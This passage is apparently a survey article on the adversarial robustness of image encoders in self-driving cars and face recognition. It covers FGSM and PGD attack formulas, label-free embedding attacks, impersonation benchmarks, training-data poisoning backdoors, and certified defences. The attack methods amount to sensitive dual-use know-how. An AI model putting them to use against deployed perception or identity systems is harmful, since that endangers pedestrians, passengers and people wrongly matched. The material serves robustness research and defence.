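# Adversarial robustness of learned representations in autonomous vehicles and face recognition

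## Learned representations and adversarial perturbations

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps working when someone alters its input to make it fail. The alterations of interest are small enough that a person would still see the same stop sign or face. Much of the research concerns finished classifiers, which take an image and output a label. Self-driving vehicles and face recognition systems depend on an earlier step that turns camera images, laser scans and other sensor readings into lists of numbers, which the system uses to make later decisions. If a small change to the image changes the numbers enough, the decision will be wrong even though the rest of the system works as designed.

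### Encoders, embeddings and heads

An encoder is the part of a learned model that turns an input into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A downstream head is the smaller model or rule that turns embeddings into a decision. In *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020) write the encoder as a function $g$ from inputs to embeddings, the head as a function $h$ from embeddings to labels, and the whole classifier as $f = h \circ g$, which applies $g$ and then $h$. They call $g$ a representation, so the term refers to the whole mapping, not just its output for one input.

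After training, pictures of the same kind tend to have embeddings that lie near one another, so the head can be very simple. Researchers therefore assess an encoder's quality with a linear probe, in which they freeze the encoder's parameters, train a linear classifier on its embeddings, and measure the classifier's accuracy. This design is vulnerable because the head receives only the embedding. If an altered picture of a cat has the same embedding as a picture of a dog, any head will give both pictures the same output.

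In supervised training, people label the pictures, and an algorithm adjusts encoder and head together to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the label. Early deep face recognition worked this way: engineers trained a network to name thousands of known people, then used one of its intermediate layers as the embedding. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, objected that one could only hope such a layer would suit new faces, and they trained the embedding directly. They took pictures in threes: an anchor $a$, another picture $p$ of the same person, and a picture $n$ of somebody else. Training pushed the encoder towards

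$$\|g(a)-g(p)\|^2 + \alpha < \|g(a)-g(n)\|^2$$

Two pictures of one person should lie closer together than pictures of two different people by at least a margin $\alpha$, set to 0.2.

Contrastive training does something similar without labels. In SimCLR, the method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), the computer takes a batch of $N$ pictures and makes two random variants of each by cropping, distorting the colours and blurring. The encoder turns all $2N$ variants into embeddings, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns each embedding into a shorter vector $z$. For two variants $i$ and $j$ of the same picture the loss is

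$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes similar vectors from dissimilar ones. The loss falls when the two variants resemble each other more than the other pictures in the batch. After training, engineers discard the projection head and keep the encoder. A linear probe on the encoder reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, matching a supervised ResNet-50, a common network design.

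Crops of one photograph share their colours, and Chen and colleagues found that a colour histogram alone was enough to tell pictures apart. They suspected that networks trained only on crops exploited this, which would explain why the colour distortion matters so much. Training reinforces any feature that lowers the loss, including features no person would use to recognise anything.

Other self-supervised methods use different training tasks. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) surveys them. Some hide patches of an image and train the network to fill in the missing pixels, while others train it to predict the embedding of the missing part. CLIP and similar models learn to match images to their captions, which Siméoni and colleagues count as weak supervision because the captions contain human-written information. Meta's DINOv3 encoder has 7 billion parameters in its largest version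 and learned from 1,689 million images without manual labels, according to *Benchmarking DINOv3 for Multi-Task Stroke Analysis on Non-Contrast CT* (2025). In Siméoni and colleagues' tests, one frozen copy matched or nearly matched specialised models on object detection, segmentation and other tasks. None of these standard objectives includes an attacker. The encoder learns to ignore the crops and colour shifts used in training, but those changes are not chosen to be the worst possible.

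### From sensor to steering, from camera to match

In a typical vehicle, cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses) feed the encoder. Detection heads locate and classify the objects around the car. Tracking links detections from frame to frame, so that a cyclist in one image is recognized as the same cyclist in the next. Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. Planning then chooses a path, and the controls steer and brake to follow it.

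Engineers used to build a separate model for each task. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, calls this approach unmaintainable at scale in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) and describes a move to fewer, larger models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the architecture. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time and outputs objects, their attributes and embeddings. A slower model trained on images and text handles unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate trajectories for the car.

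Research systems share even more between tasks. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats UniAD as the turning point because it organised detection, tracking, mapping and prediction around the final plan. *UniLION* (2025) compresses all sensor data into one bird's-eye-view grid of features, which separate task heads use in parallel. A perturbed value in a shared embedding like this can reach every head at once, whereas in older systems that ran the steps in sequence, a false detection had to survive tracking before it reached the planner.

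Waymo uses an onboard layer to check each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. This layer should catch a path through a known obstacle. A path through an obstacle that the encoder missed is harder to catch, and much depends on where the layer gets its information about the road. Waymo calls the layer independent, though Waymo's decoder also generates signals for trajectory validation.

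Face recognition systems have a shorter processing chain. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), da Hora's critique of the technology, gives the data sizes. A surveillance image holds about 2 million pixel values. A detector finds the face and five landmarks on it, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. Alignment rotates and scales the face into a standard picture of 112 by 112 pixels. The encoder, which in her example is trained with the popular ArcFace method, reduces that picture to an embedding of 512 numbers. The system compares this with a stored embedding to produce a score, then applies a threshold to decide "same person" or "different person". Mistakes can enter before the encoder runs. *CipherFace* (2025) cites research attributing up to 42% of a system's overall performance to detection and another 6% to alignment.

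Official documents often call the embedding a template, as does the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). The comparison can be one-to-one (is this the passport's holder?) or one-to-many (is this person in the database?).

The head here is a single threshold, which operators set very differently. Two surveillance designs both compare 512-number ArcFace embeddings by cosine similarity. *City Sentinel* (2026) declares a match above 0.35, while *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a system for finding missing people in crowds, requires 0.72. A pair of faces that scores 0.5 would therefore match in the first system but not in the second. A lower threshold makes impersonation (matching someone else) easier because the attacker doesn't have to move the embedding as far, while a higher one makes dodging (failing to match oneself) easier.

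### The perturbation set

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to make a model fail, that leaves the input the same to a human judge. Nobody can compute the second half of that definition, so researchers replace it with a limit on size. The attacker may submit any input in the set

$$\mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon) = \{x' : \Delta(x',x) \le \epsilon\}$$

where $x$ is the original, $\Delta$ is some measure of the distance between two inputs, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The usual choice for $\Delta$ is the max norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.03, every value may rise or fall by up to 0.03, and all of them may do so at once. A classifier is robust at $x$ for that budget if it gets every member of the set right.

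The set of allowed perturbations only roughly approximates human judgement of whether two images look alike. A person would not notice a finely striped picture shifting one pixel sideways, but that change is far outside the set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the max norm in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and named better measures of visual similarity as an important direction for research.

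*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) first showed that changes too small to see could make deep networks misclassify an image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) offered an explanation for this and a much faster attack.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" found that small perturbations chosen to cause errors harmed the classification of handwritten digits more than heavy random noise did. With random noise at a standard deviation of 1, people could hardly read the digits, but 51% were still classified correctly. With chosen perturbations at a standard deviation of about 0.06, none were. The paper also tested a classifier built on a learned representation. Szegedy and colleagues trained a car classifier on the features of a network that had learned from unlabelled YouTube images, without changing that network, and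 found altered images of cars that the classifier no longer recognised.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the gap with simple arithmetic. A unit in a network multiplies its $n$ inputs by weights and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so their effect grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. An aligned colour face has 37,632 values (112 × 112 × 3), so for weights of similar size the attacker's change moves the sum about 190 times as far as a typical random one. A real network stacks many such units with nonlinear steps between them, so this argument gives an intuition rather than a full account. Theorists are still working on the question, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial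 Perturbations* (2026) indicates.

### Two standard attacks

The fast attack of 2014 is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

$J$ is the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on input $x$ with correct label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the rate at which the loss would change if each pixel value rose slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, and multiplying by $\epsilon$ shifts every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount in a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues changed a well-known network's answer on a photograph with $\epsilon = 0.007$, equivalent to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store. To steer the model towards a particular wrong answer, the attacker replaces $y$ with that answer and subtracts the step instead of adding it. *Towards Evaluating the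 Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM is designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest change that works.

A single large step relies on the gradient at the starting point, and the gradient may point elsewhere a short way along. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and looks again after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon)}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^t} J(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

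The attack usually starts from a random point inside the permitted set. At each round $t$, it computes the gradient at the current image $x^t$ and moves every value by a small step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any value that is more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to within that limit. For example, if a pixel starts at its original value of 0.50, with $\epsilon = 0.03$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, three upward steps take it to 0.53. A fourth would take it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53. A final operation keeps all values between 0 and 1 so that the result is a valid image.

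Mądry and colleagues restarted the PGD attack from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark. However, the conjecture rests on experiments with small images. In *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022) also warn of gradient masking, where a model gives misleading gradients but remains vulnerable, so PGD can fail even when the model is not robust.

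PGD also serves as a training method. In adversarial training the computer attacks each training picture first and then adjusts the model on the attacked version:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in\mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon)} J(\theta,x',y)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the engineer solves the outer minimization. Neither attack needs a label, because the same steps work on an encoder with no head if $J$ is replaced by the distance between two embeddings.

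### What the attacker knows and where the change happens

FGSM and PGD both need gradients, so they are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's internals. A black-box attacker can only query the target model, or attack a substitute model and hope that the attack also works on the target. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute, uses the same division.

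Adversarial perturbations made for one model can transfer to another, but their success varies widely. When Szegedy and colleagues tested models on altered digits made for other models, error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. The best model that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, kept 46% accuracy against white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the model, and more than 64% against black-box attacks, in which the attacker does not. Even without that access, attackers caused the model to misclassify about a third of the images.

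An attacker may have access to only part of a model. Petrov and Kwiatkowska describe an attacker who has full access to a public encoder but none to the private classifier on top of it. The attacker alters a picture until its embedding resembles that of a chosen target. Because the classifier works from the embedding, it then classifies the altered picture as it would the target.

A digital attack edits the data after the sensor has recorded it, while a physical attack changes the scene that the sensor records, as with the stickers that Eykholt and colleagues put on stop signs or the printed eyeglass frames of Sharif and colleagues. A physical attack has to work across changes in distance, angle and lighting. It also needs different limits on the size of the change, because a sticker alters a few pixels a great deal and a max-norm limit of 0.03 doesn't describe that. A robustness score for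 one kind of attack therefore can't be used as a score for the other.

### Neighbouring failures

Fog also changes images and causes errors, but nobody optimised it against the model. It is an ordinary corruption, and more sensors can help. Waymo, for example, relies on radar where fog obscures the cameras. Distribution shift is a mismatch between the conditions in training and those in use, as when a vehicle trained on dry Californian streets drives in snow for the first time. Every input may still be clean. Both problems call for tests of average performance under realistic conditions, whereas adversarial robustness concerns performance on the worst input in a set. The digit experiment shows how much average and worst-case performance can differ.

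In sensor spoofing, an attacker feeds the sensor a false signal, such as laser pulses timed so that a lidar registers an object on an empty road. This makes the measurement false, whereas in an adversarial attack the measurement is accurate but the model processes it incorrectly. In *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025) regard the defences against spoofing and similar attacks as relatively mature.

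In a presentation attack, the attacker shows a face camera a mask or a photograph of the victim. The encoder may be entirely correct, since the photograph does look like the victim, but the system lacks a check that a live person is in front of the camera. In the reverse case, adversarial impersonation, the attacker is a live person who looks like himself, but the encoder gives him someone else's embedding.

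Poisoning attacks happen during training. An attacker might add to the training data pictures of stop signs that carry a small yellow square and the label "speed limit". The trained model then has a backdoor, meaning that it behaves normally until a yellow square appears. NIST treats poisoning separately from evasion, its term for attacks on a model that has finished training. The boundaries between types of attack are not always clear. Light projected onto a road sign is a physical adversarial attack, but light shone into the camera is closer to spoofing.

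### Who bears the errors

Mądry and colleagues listed face recognition and vision for autonomous cars among the security-critical uses of classifiers, and Zhu and colleagues call both safety-critical. The people at risk often did not choose the system. A vehicle that fails to detect a pedestrian endangers the pedestrian, and one that brakes for an obstacle that isn't there endangers its passengers and the driver behind.

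In face recognition, a false match in a one-to-one check lets a stranger into someone's phone or account. In a one-to-many police search, a false match implicates an innocent person. According to the National Academies, recent false arrests involving the technology typically followed such a match, and the chance of one grows with the size of the database. An attacker who can manipulate an embedding could cause a false match on purpose. A missed match locks out the rightful user or lets a wanted person go undetected.

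In some systems, a person reviews the model's score before anyone acts on it. The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) explains that British police face recognition searches return a list of candidates above a set threshold, and the Home Office states that trained operators make the decisions. A vehicle in traffic has no time for such a review. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues point out that perception feeds planning and control with little or no human oversight.

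The other reason for concern is that large encoders are expensive to train, so developers build on public ones. Within about a month of DINOv3's release, researchers had applied it to stroke scans, and by March 2026 *DinoDental* (2026) was testing it on dental images. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues list its predecessor, DINOv2, among the general-purpose models used in autonomous systems, and they warn that such systems inherit the models' weaknesses as well as their strengths. An attacker can download the encoder and develop attacks on it without sending suspicious queries to the target product.

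How useful an attacker's copy of a public encoder is depends partly on how the developer adapted the encoder. *DinoDental* compares the three common options. A frozen encoder is identical to the attacker's copy. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, so the copy becomes an approximation. LoRA keeps the original weights and trains small additions alongside them, so the attacker has most of the encoder but doesn't know the additions.

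## Measuring how far a perturbation moves an embedding

An attacker who has downloaded an encoder can calculate exactly how far a perturbation moves an embedding, but judging whether that distance matters is much harder. A shift of 3 units is negligible if the encoder usually places unrelated pictures 100 units apart. If it usually places them 2 units apart, the same shift leaves the altered picture farther from its original than most unrelated pictures are from each other. The significance of a given distance also varies within a single encoder, because some regions of the embedding space are far more crowded than others.

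It is harder to tell whether an attack has succeeded on an embedding than on a classifier, where the label either changes or doesn't. Researchers used to get around this by putting a linear probe on the encoder and counting the probe's mistakes under attack. That measures robustness for only one task and one set of labels, and it doesn't show whether the encoder or the probe caused the mistakes. In 2022, Petrov and Kwiatkowska proposed a family of measures that need neither labels nor a task. These are still the best place to start because later work on newer encoders mostly reports cruder measures, but the 2022 results themselves are out of date.

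### Attacks that need no labels

Petrov and Kwiatkowska call the label-free versions of FGSM and PGD U-FGSM and U-PGD, with the U standing for "unsupervised". The distance $d$ between two embeddings, which replaces the loss, is usually the ordinary Euclidean one. The untargeted version of U-PGD pushes the embedding away from its starting point in whatever direction works:

$$\hat{x}^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon)}\Big(\hat{x}^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\hat{x}^{t}}\, d(g(\hat{x}^{t}), g(x))\big)\Big)$$

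The targeted version pulls the embedding of picture $x_i$ towards that of another picture $x_j$, so the sign flips:

$$\hat{x}^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}(x_i,\epsilon)}\Big(\hat{x}^{t} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\hat{x}^{t}}\, d(g(\hat{x}^{t}), g(x_j))\big)\Big)$$

The symbols and the random starting point are the same as in ordinary PGD. For the untargeted attack the random start is a necessity. At the original picture the distance to the original is zero, which is its minimum, so the gradient there gives no direction to move in. U-FGSM takes only one step and solves the same problem with a tiny random shift $\eta$:

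$$\hat{x} = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, d(g(x), g(x+\eta))\big)$$

Targeted U-FGSM subtracts a step along the gradient of $d(g(x_i), g(x_j))$ and needs no shift, because the two embeddings already differ.

### Turning distances into measures

The *universal quantile* compares the attack's displacement with the distances between random pairs of clean pictures $x'$ and $x''$:

$$q = \mathbb{P}_{x',x''}\big[d(g(x'),g(x'')) \le d(g(\hat{x}),g(x))\big]$$

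A value of 99% means that the attack moved the picture farther from itself than 99% of unrelated pairs are from each other. For targeted attacks Petrov and Kwiatkowska use the *relative quantile*, which despite its name is a plain ratio, where $\hat{x}_{i\to j}$ is picture $i$ after an attack towards picture $j$:

$$\frac{d(g(\hat{x}_{i\to j}),g(x_j))}{d(g(x_i),g(x_j))}$$

At 40%, the attack has closed 60% of the gap to its target.

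Neither number takes crowding into account. *Breakaway risk* does. It is the probability that the worst untargeted perturbation of $x$ lands closer to some other random picture $x'$ than to $x$ itself:

$$\mathbb{P}_{x,x'}\big[d(g(\hat{x}),g(x')) < d(g(\hat{x}),g(x))\big], \qquad \hat{x} \in \arg\max_{\tilde{x}\in\mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon)} d(g(x),g(\tilde{x}))$$

*Nearest-neighbour accuracy* is a stricter relative. For a set $D'$ of attacked pictures and a larger collection $D$, it is the share whose closest clean embedding is still their own original:

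$$\frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{x\in D'} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{no } x'\in D,\ x'\neq x,\ \text{has } d(g(x'),g(\hat{x})) < d(g(x),g(\hat{x}))\big]$$

The same failure can look very different under breakaway risk and nearest-neighbour accuracy. Suppose that in a collection of a million pictures, 1,000 other pictures are closer to the attacked embedding than the original is. That picture contributes a breakaway risk of only 0.1%, but it counts as a complete failure for nearest-neighbour accuracy. Nearest-neighbour accuracy therefore matters when searching a large database for the best match.

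The last two measures let the attacker alter both pictures, each towards the other. *Overlap risk* is the probability that they pass each other on the way:

$$\mathbb{P}_{x_i,x_j}\big[d(g(x_i),g(\hat{x}_{j\to i})) < d(g(x_i),g(\hat{x}_{i\to j}))\big]$$

The *adversarial margin* records by how much, as a share of the original distance:

$$\frac{d(g(x_i),g(\hat{x}_{j\to i})) - d(g(x_i),g(\hat{x}_{i\to j}))}{d(g(x_i),g(x_j))}$$

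As a one-dimensional example, suppose two pictures have clean embeddings at 0 and 10. An attack moves the first picture from 0 to 6, and another moves the second from 10 to 3. The altered second picture is then at distance 3 from the first picture's clean embedding, closer than the first picture's own altered version, which is at distance 6. The two pictures therefore overlap, with a margin of (3 − 6)/10 = −0.3. The relative quantiles are 4/10 for the first attack and 3/10 for the second. If the untargeted attack also moves the first picture to 6, that is a breakaway, because 6 is nearer to 10 than to 0.

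A negative margin guarantees that the two reachable ranges intersect only when the embeddings lie on a line. In hundreds of dimensions, the two altered embeddings can move in directions that never bring them together, so overlap risk is a warning sign that two pictures may be confused, not proof.

### The 2022 benchmark

Petrov and Kwiatkowska applied the measures to six self-supervised encoders based on ResNet50, and to an ordinary supervised ResNet50 with its last layer removed. They attacked pictures from PASS, a photograph collection that contains no people. As a practical test, they also used targeted U-PGD to give each cat picture a dog's embedding and each dog picture a cat's, then checked whether a linear probe misclassified the pictures. The attack had no access to the probe.

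| Encoder | Overlap risk | Median margin | Breakaway risk | Nearest-neighbour accuracy | Impersonation, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (supervised) | 92.5% | −18.6% | 0.120% | 0.0% | 89.9% |
| PixPro | 39.6% | 4.1% | 0.190% | 0.0% | 86.7% |
| AMDIM | 34.3% | 2.7% | 0.414% | 0.1% | 91.0% |
| SimCLRv2 | 45.6% | 1.2% | 0.039% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| SimSiam | 40.7% | 1.6% | 0.146% | 0.0% | 80.6% |
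| MOCO, non-semantic negatives | 93.5% | −27.2% | 0.211% | 0.0% | 85.6% |
| MOCOv2 | 91.8% | −16.5% | 0.254% | 0.0% | 76.4% |

No encoder is best on every measure. AMDIM, for example, has the lowest overlap risk but the highest breakaway risk. Nearest-neighbour accuracy is close to zero in every case, which means that after an attack, the embedding of almost every image is closer to that of a different image than to that of its own original.

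The last column shows a mismatch between overlap risk and robustness in the cat-and-dog test. AMDIM had the best overlap risk but was the easiest to fool, while MOCOv2 had very poor overlap risk but was the hardest to fool. Overlap risk would therefore have been a bad guide for choosing among these encoders. Petrov and Kwiatkowska list finding measures that better predict downstream robustness as future work.

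Some of the apparent differences between encoders also reflect how long the attack ran. Under an untargeted attack with $\epsilon = 0.05$, PixPro failed more slowly than the others. Its median universal quantile was 14% after 5 steps, compared with 99% for the supervised ResNet50, and rose to 86% after 10 steps. After 50 steps, all seven encoders were at 99.9%.

Another sign that the attacks were too weak is that the 50-step targeted attack got slightly worse at reaching its target on all seven encoders when Petrov and Kwiatkowska doubled the budget from 0.05 to 0.10. On AMDIM, the remaining distance rose from 44% to 47%. The larger budget allows every picture that the smaller one does, so the true worst case can't get milder. The step size probably explains the result. Fifty steps of 0.001 move a pixel value by at most 0.05, so an attack that starts at a random point in the larger set can't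 cross it. The published figures are best read as lower limits on how vulnerable these encoders were.

### What fine-tuning bought

Petrov and Kwiatkowska then trained MOCOv2 for ten more rounds on adversarially perturbed images. They made three variants, one each with targeted U-PGD, untargeted U-PGD, and PGD on MOCOv2's contrastive loss.

| Measure | MOCOv2 | Targeted | Untargeted | Contrastive loss |
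|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe accuracy, clean | 67% | 60% | 60% | 57% |
| Overlap risk | 91.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Breakaway risk | 0.254% | 0.049% | 0.001% | 0.000% |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | 0% | 17.0% | 35.6% | 64.4% |
| Impersonation, 3 steps | 34.2% | 18.9% | 15.7% | 15.2% |
| Impersonation, 10 steps | 62.8% | 60.1% | 56.3% | 54.6% |
| Impersonation, 50 steps | 76.4% | 76.2% | 71.8% | 71.9% |

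Fine-tuning appears to solve the problem on the label-free measures. The paper reports that even the worst fine-tuned version beats the best standard encoder on every such measure. This is nearly right, but SimCLRv2, a standard encoder, has a breakaway risk of 0.039%, lower than the targeted variant's 0.049%. Fine-tuning also reduced ordinary accuracy by 7 to 10 points.

The impersonation results are much less encouraging. The success rate of a 3-step attack fell by about half, but that of a 50-step attack hardly changed. The attacker still turns cats into dogs 72% of the time, even though the overlap risk is zero. This must be partly because the overlap test used only 10 steps of 0.001, so each pixel value could move by at most 0.01 after the random start, in a budget of 0.05. The impersonation pictures that Petrov and Kwiatkowska print come from a far stronger attack, with 50 steps of 0.01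 and a budget of 0.10.

A reasonable reply is that the successful 50-step attacks on the fine-tuned encoders left visible distortions, sometimes resembling the target animal, that a person checking the picture could notice. If the change would make a person see a different animal, it is no longer an adversarial perturbation. But most of these distortions would be noticed only if somebody looked at the image, and nobody checks the images in a moving car.

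The same three kinds of fine-tuning also failed to protect MOCOv3 against impersonation. This newer design replaces the convolutional ResNet with a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and processes them together. Fine-tuning reduced its overlap risk from 63% to between 4% and 10%, but impersonation at 50 steps rose from 90% to about 95%. Petrov and Kwiatkowska suspect that the training settings caused this, rather than transformers as such. A team that tracked only overlap risk would have mistaken the encoder more vulnerable to impersonation for an improvement.

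### Newer encoders and longer attacks

Most encoders that developers now build on are transformers, and researchers have attacked many of them. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, ran an untargeted embedding attack on 18 of them, including DINOv2, MAE and I-JEPA. The attack used 50 steps and a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. They saved each attacked picture as an ordinary image file and reloaded it before testing, so the effect had to survive rounding. The attack on DINOv2 fooled a classifier and a segmentation model.

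They measure displacement by cosine similarity, after subtracting the average embedding of a set of ordinary pictures. The subtraction matters because a large component shared by all the embeddings can hide the differences between them. For example, the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If the average is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. Petrov and Kwiatkowska's results for MAE seem to show this effect in a real encoder. After 5 steps of a targeted attack, the cosine similarity to the target was already 0.99, but the Euclidean distance was still 81% of its starting value. Without the subtraction, cosine similarity is almost uninformative for such an encoder.

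Attacks can make DINOv2's embeddings nearly perpendicular to the originals. *Robustness Tokens* (2025), which proposes a defence for transformers, reports an average cosine similarity of 0.05 to 0.09 between attacked and original embeddings for three sizes of DINOv2. The larger versions did no better than the small one. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) plots embeddings from ImageBind, an encoder that handles several kinds of data, in two dimensions. After PGD with a budget of 0.1, the embeddings of ten classes of photographs became indistinguishable on the plot. That budget is about three times the one in *Robustness Tokens*, and a two-dimensional plot can distort distances, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement.

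Fine-tuning can reduce DINOv2's weakness, though. *LORE* (2025), which fine-tunes encoders to keep their embeddings stable under attack, found that DINOv2 can reach much higher robustness than CLIP for the same perturbations and data. An encoder's robustness score before fine-tuning therefore doesn't show how much this kind of training will improve it.

A single distance can also miss damage. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) compared attacks on the final embedding with attacks on attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to weigh image patches against one another. Embedding attacks were better at breaking classification and retrieval, while attention attacks were better at breaking captioning, segmentation and depth estimation. Vehicles depend heavily on segmentation and depth estimation, so a vehicle encoder needs to be measured on its patch-level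 features as well as on one summary vector.

The most useful new evidence on attack length comes from *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which put linear heads on 42 frozen encoders and attacked them with 10 steps of PGD, then with 200. ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its correct answers after the short attack but 8.4% after the long one, while a small DINO transformer lost only 2 points. Across all 42 encoders, the rank correlation between the short-attack score and the further loss under the long attack was −0.006, so the short attack did not predict which encoders would lose the most.

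Lengthening the attack raised the computing time in this study from about 2 to 41 GPU-hours, so Huang and colleagues looked for an early warning in the short attack's records. Let $M$ be the margin, which is the head's score for the right class minus its highest score for any other class. Let $L$ be the largest drop in that margin that the gradient at the clean picture predicts. They define *drift* as the extra drop that the repeated attack achieves beyond a single step, divided by $L$. Suppose $M = 2$ and $L = 1$, one step removes 0.9, and ten steps remove 1.5. The margin is still 0.5, so the picture counts as a survivor. But the drift is 0.6, which shows that repeated steps reduce the margin much more than a single step does. If 200 steps remove 2.1, the margin falls below zero and the picture fails.

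Median drift after 10 steps had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the later collapse. Seventeen encoders lost at least 20 points under the longer attack. If computing time had allowed only 11 retests, choosing encoders by drift would have identified 11 of the 17, and choosing by the short-attack score would have identified 5. The method needs labels and a trained head, so it doesn't replace the 2022 measures, but it gives strong reason to distrust any of them after 10 steps.

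Label-free measures of representation quality have a similar weakness, even when no attacker is involved. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) found that their reliability depends on the encoder's architecture and training objective, and advised using them with caution.

### Replacing the attack with a proof

An attack can show that an encoder is weak, but a failed attack doesn't show that it is robust, because a better one might still succeed. *Robustness Verification for Contrastive Learning* (Wang and Liu, 2022) addresses this with a method called RVCL. Given a picture $x^+$ and an unrelated picture $x^-$, the encoder is verified for this pair at budget $\epsilon$ if every permitted version of $x^+$ stays more similar to $x^+$ than to $x^-$, by cosine similarity. The *robust radius* is the largest budget for which that holds.

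The clever part is that existing tools can check this. The embeddings of the two clean pictures are fixed, so for an altered picture $x'$ the comparison comes down to the sign of one sum:

$$\left(\frac{g(x^+)}{\|g(x^+)\|} - \frac{g(x^-)}{\|g(x^-)\|}\right)^{\!\top} g(x') > 0$$

This is one more linear layer on top of the encoder, so Wang and Liu could use verifiers built for ordinary classifiers. These verifiers compute a guaranteed lower bound on the output over the whole perturbation set. If the lower bound is positive, no attack of that size can succeed on that pair. Searching over perturbation sizes gives a certified radius, which may be smaller than the true robust radius but never larger.

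RVCL and breakaway risk both concern the case where a perturbed image's embedding ends up closer to a different image's embedding than to the original's. Breakaway risk uses attacks, which give an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that causes this, while RVCL uses a verifier to compute a lower bound.

In Wang and Liu's tests, encoders trained against stronger attacks had larger certified radii. For one of these encoders, about 90% of 500 small photographs had average radii between 0.044 and 0.093. Wang and Liu also prove, using a fitted probability distribution, that the encoder's robust radius is an upper bound on that of a classifier built on top of it. The classifier's radius must therefore be small if the encoder's is, but it can also be small when the encoder's is large.

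The bigger limitation is scale. Wang and Liu tested small convolutional networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's tiny photographs, so their results don't cover an encoder the size of DINOv2.

### Randomized smoothing

The main alternative for large networks is randomized smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) treats the network as a black box and changes how the system uses it. The system makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of each copy, classifies all the copies, and returns the most common answer.

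The guarantee rests on the fact that a small shift of the input can't change the noisy copies very much as a group. Suppose there are two classes and the right one wins a share $p$ of the votes. Cohen and colleagues show that the classifier that loses votes fastest has a flat boundary, at right angles to the attacker's shift. Even for that classifier, after a shift $\delta$ the right class keeps a share of

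$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The right class still wins if this is above one half, which is the case whenever

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

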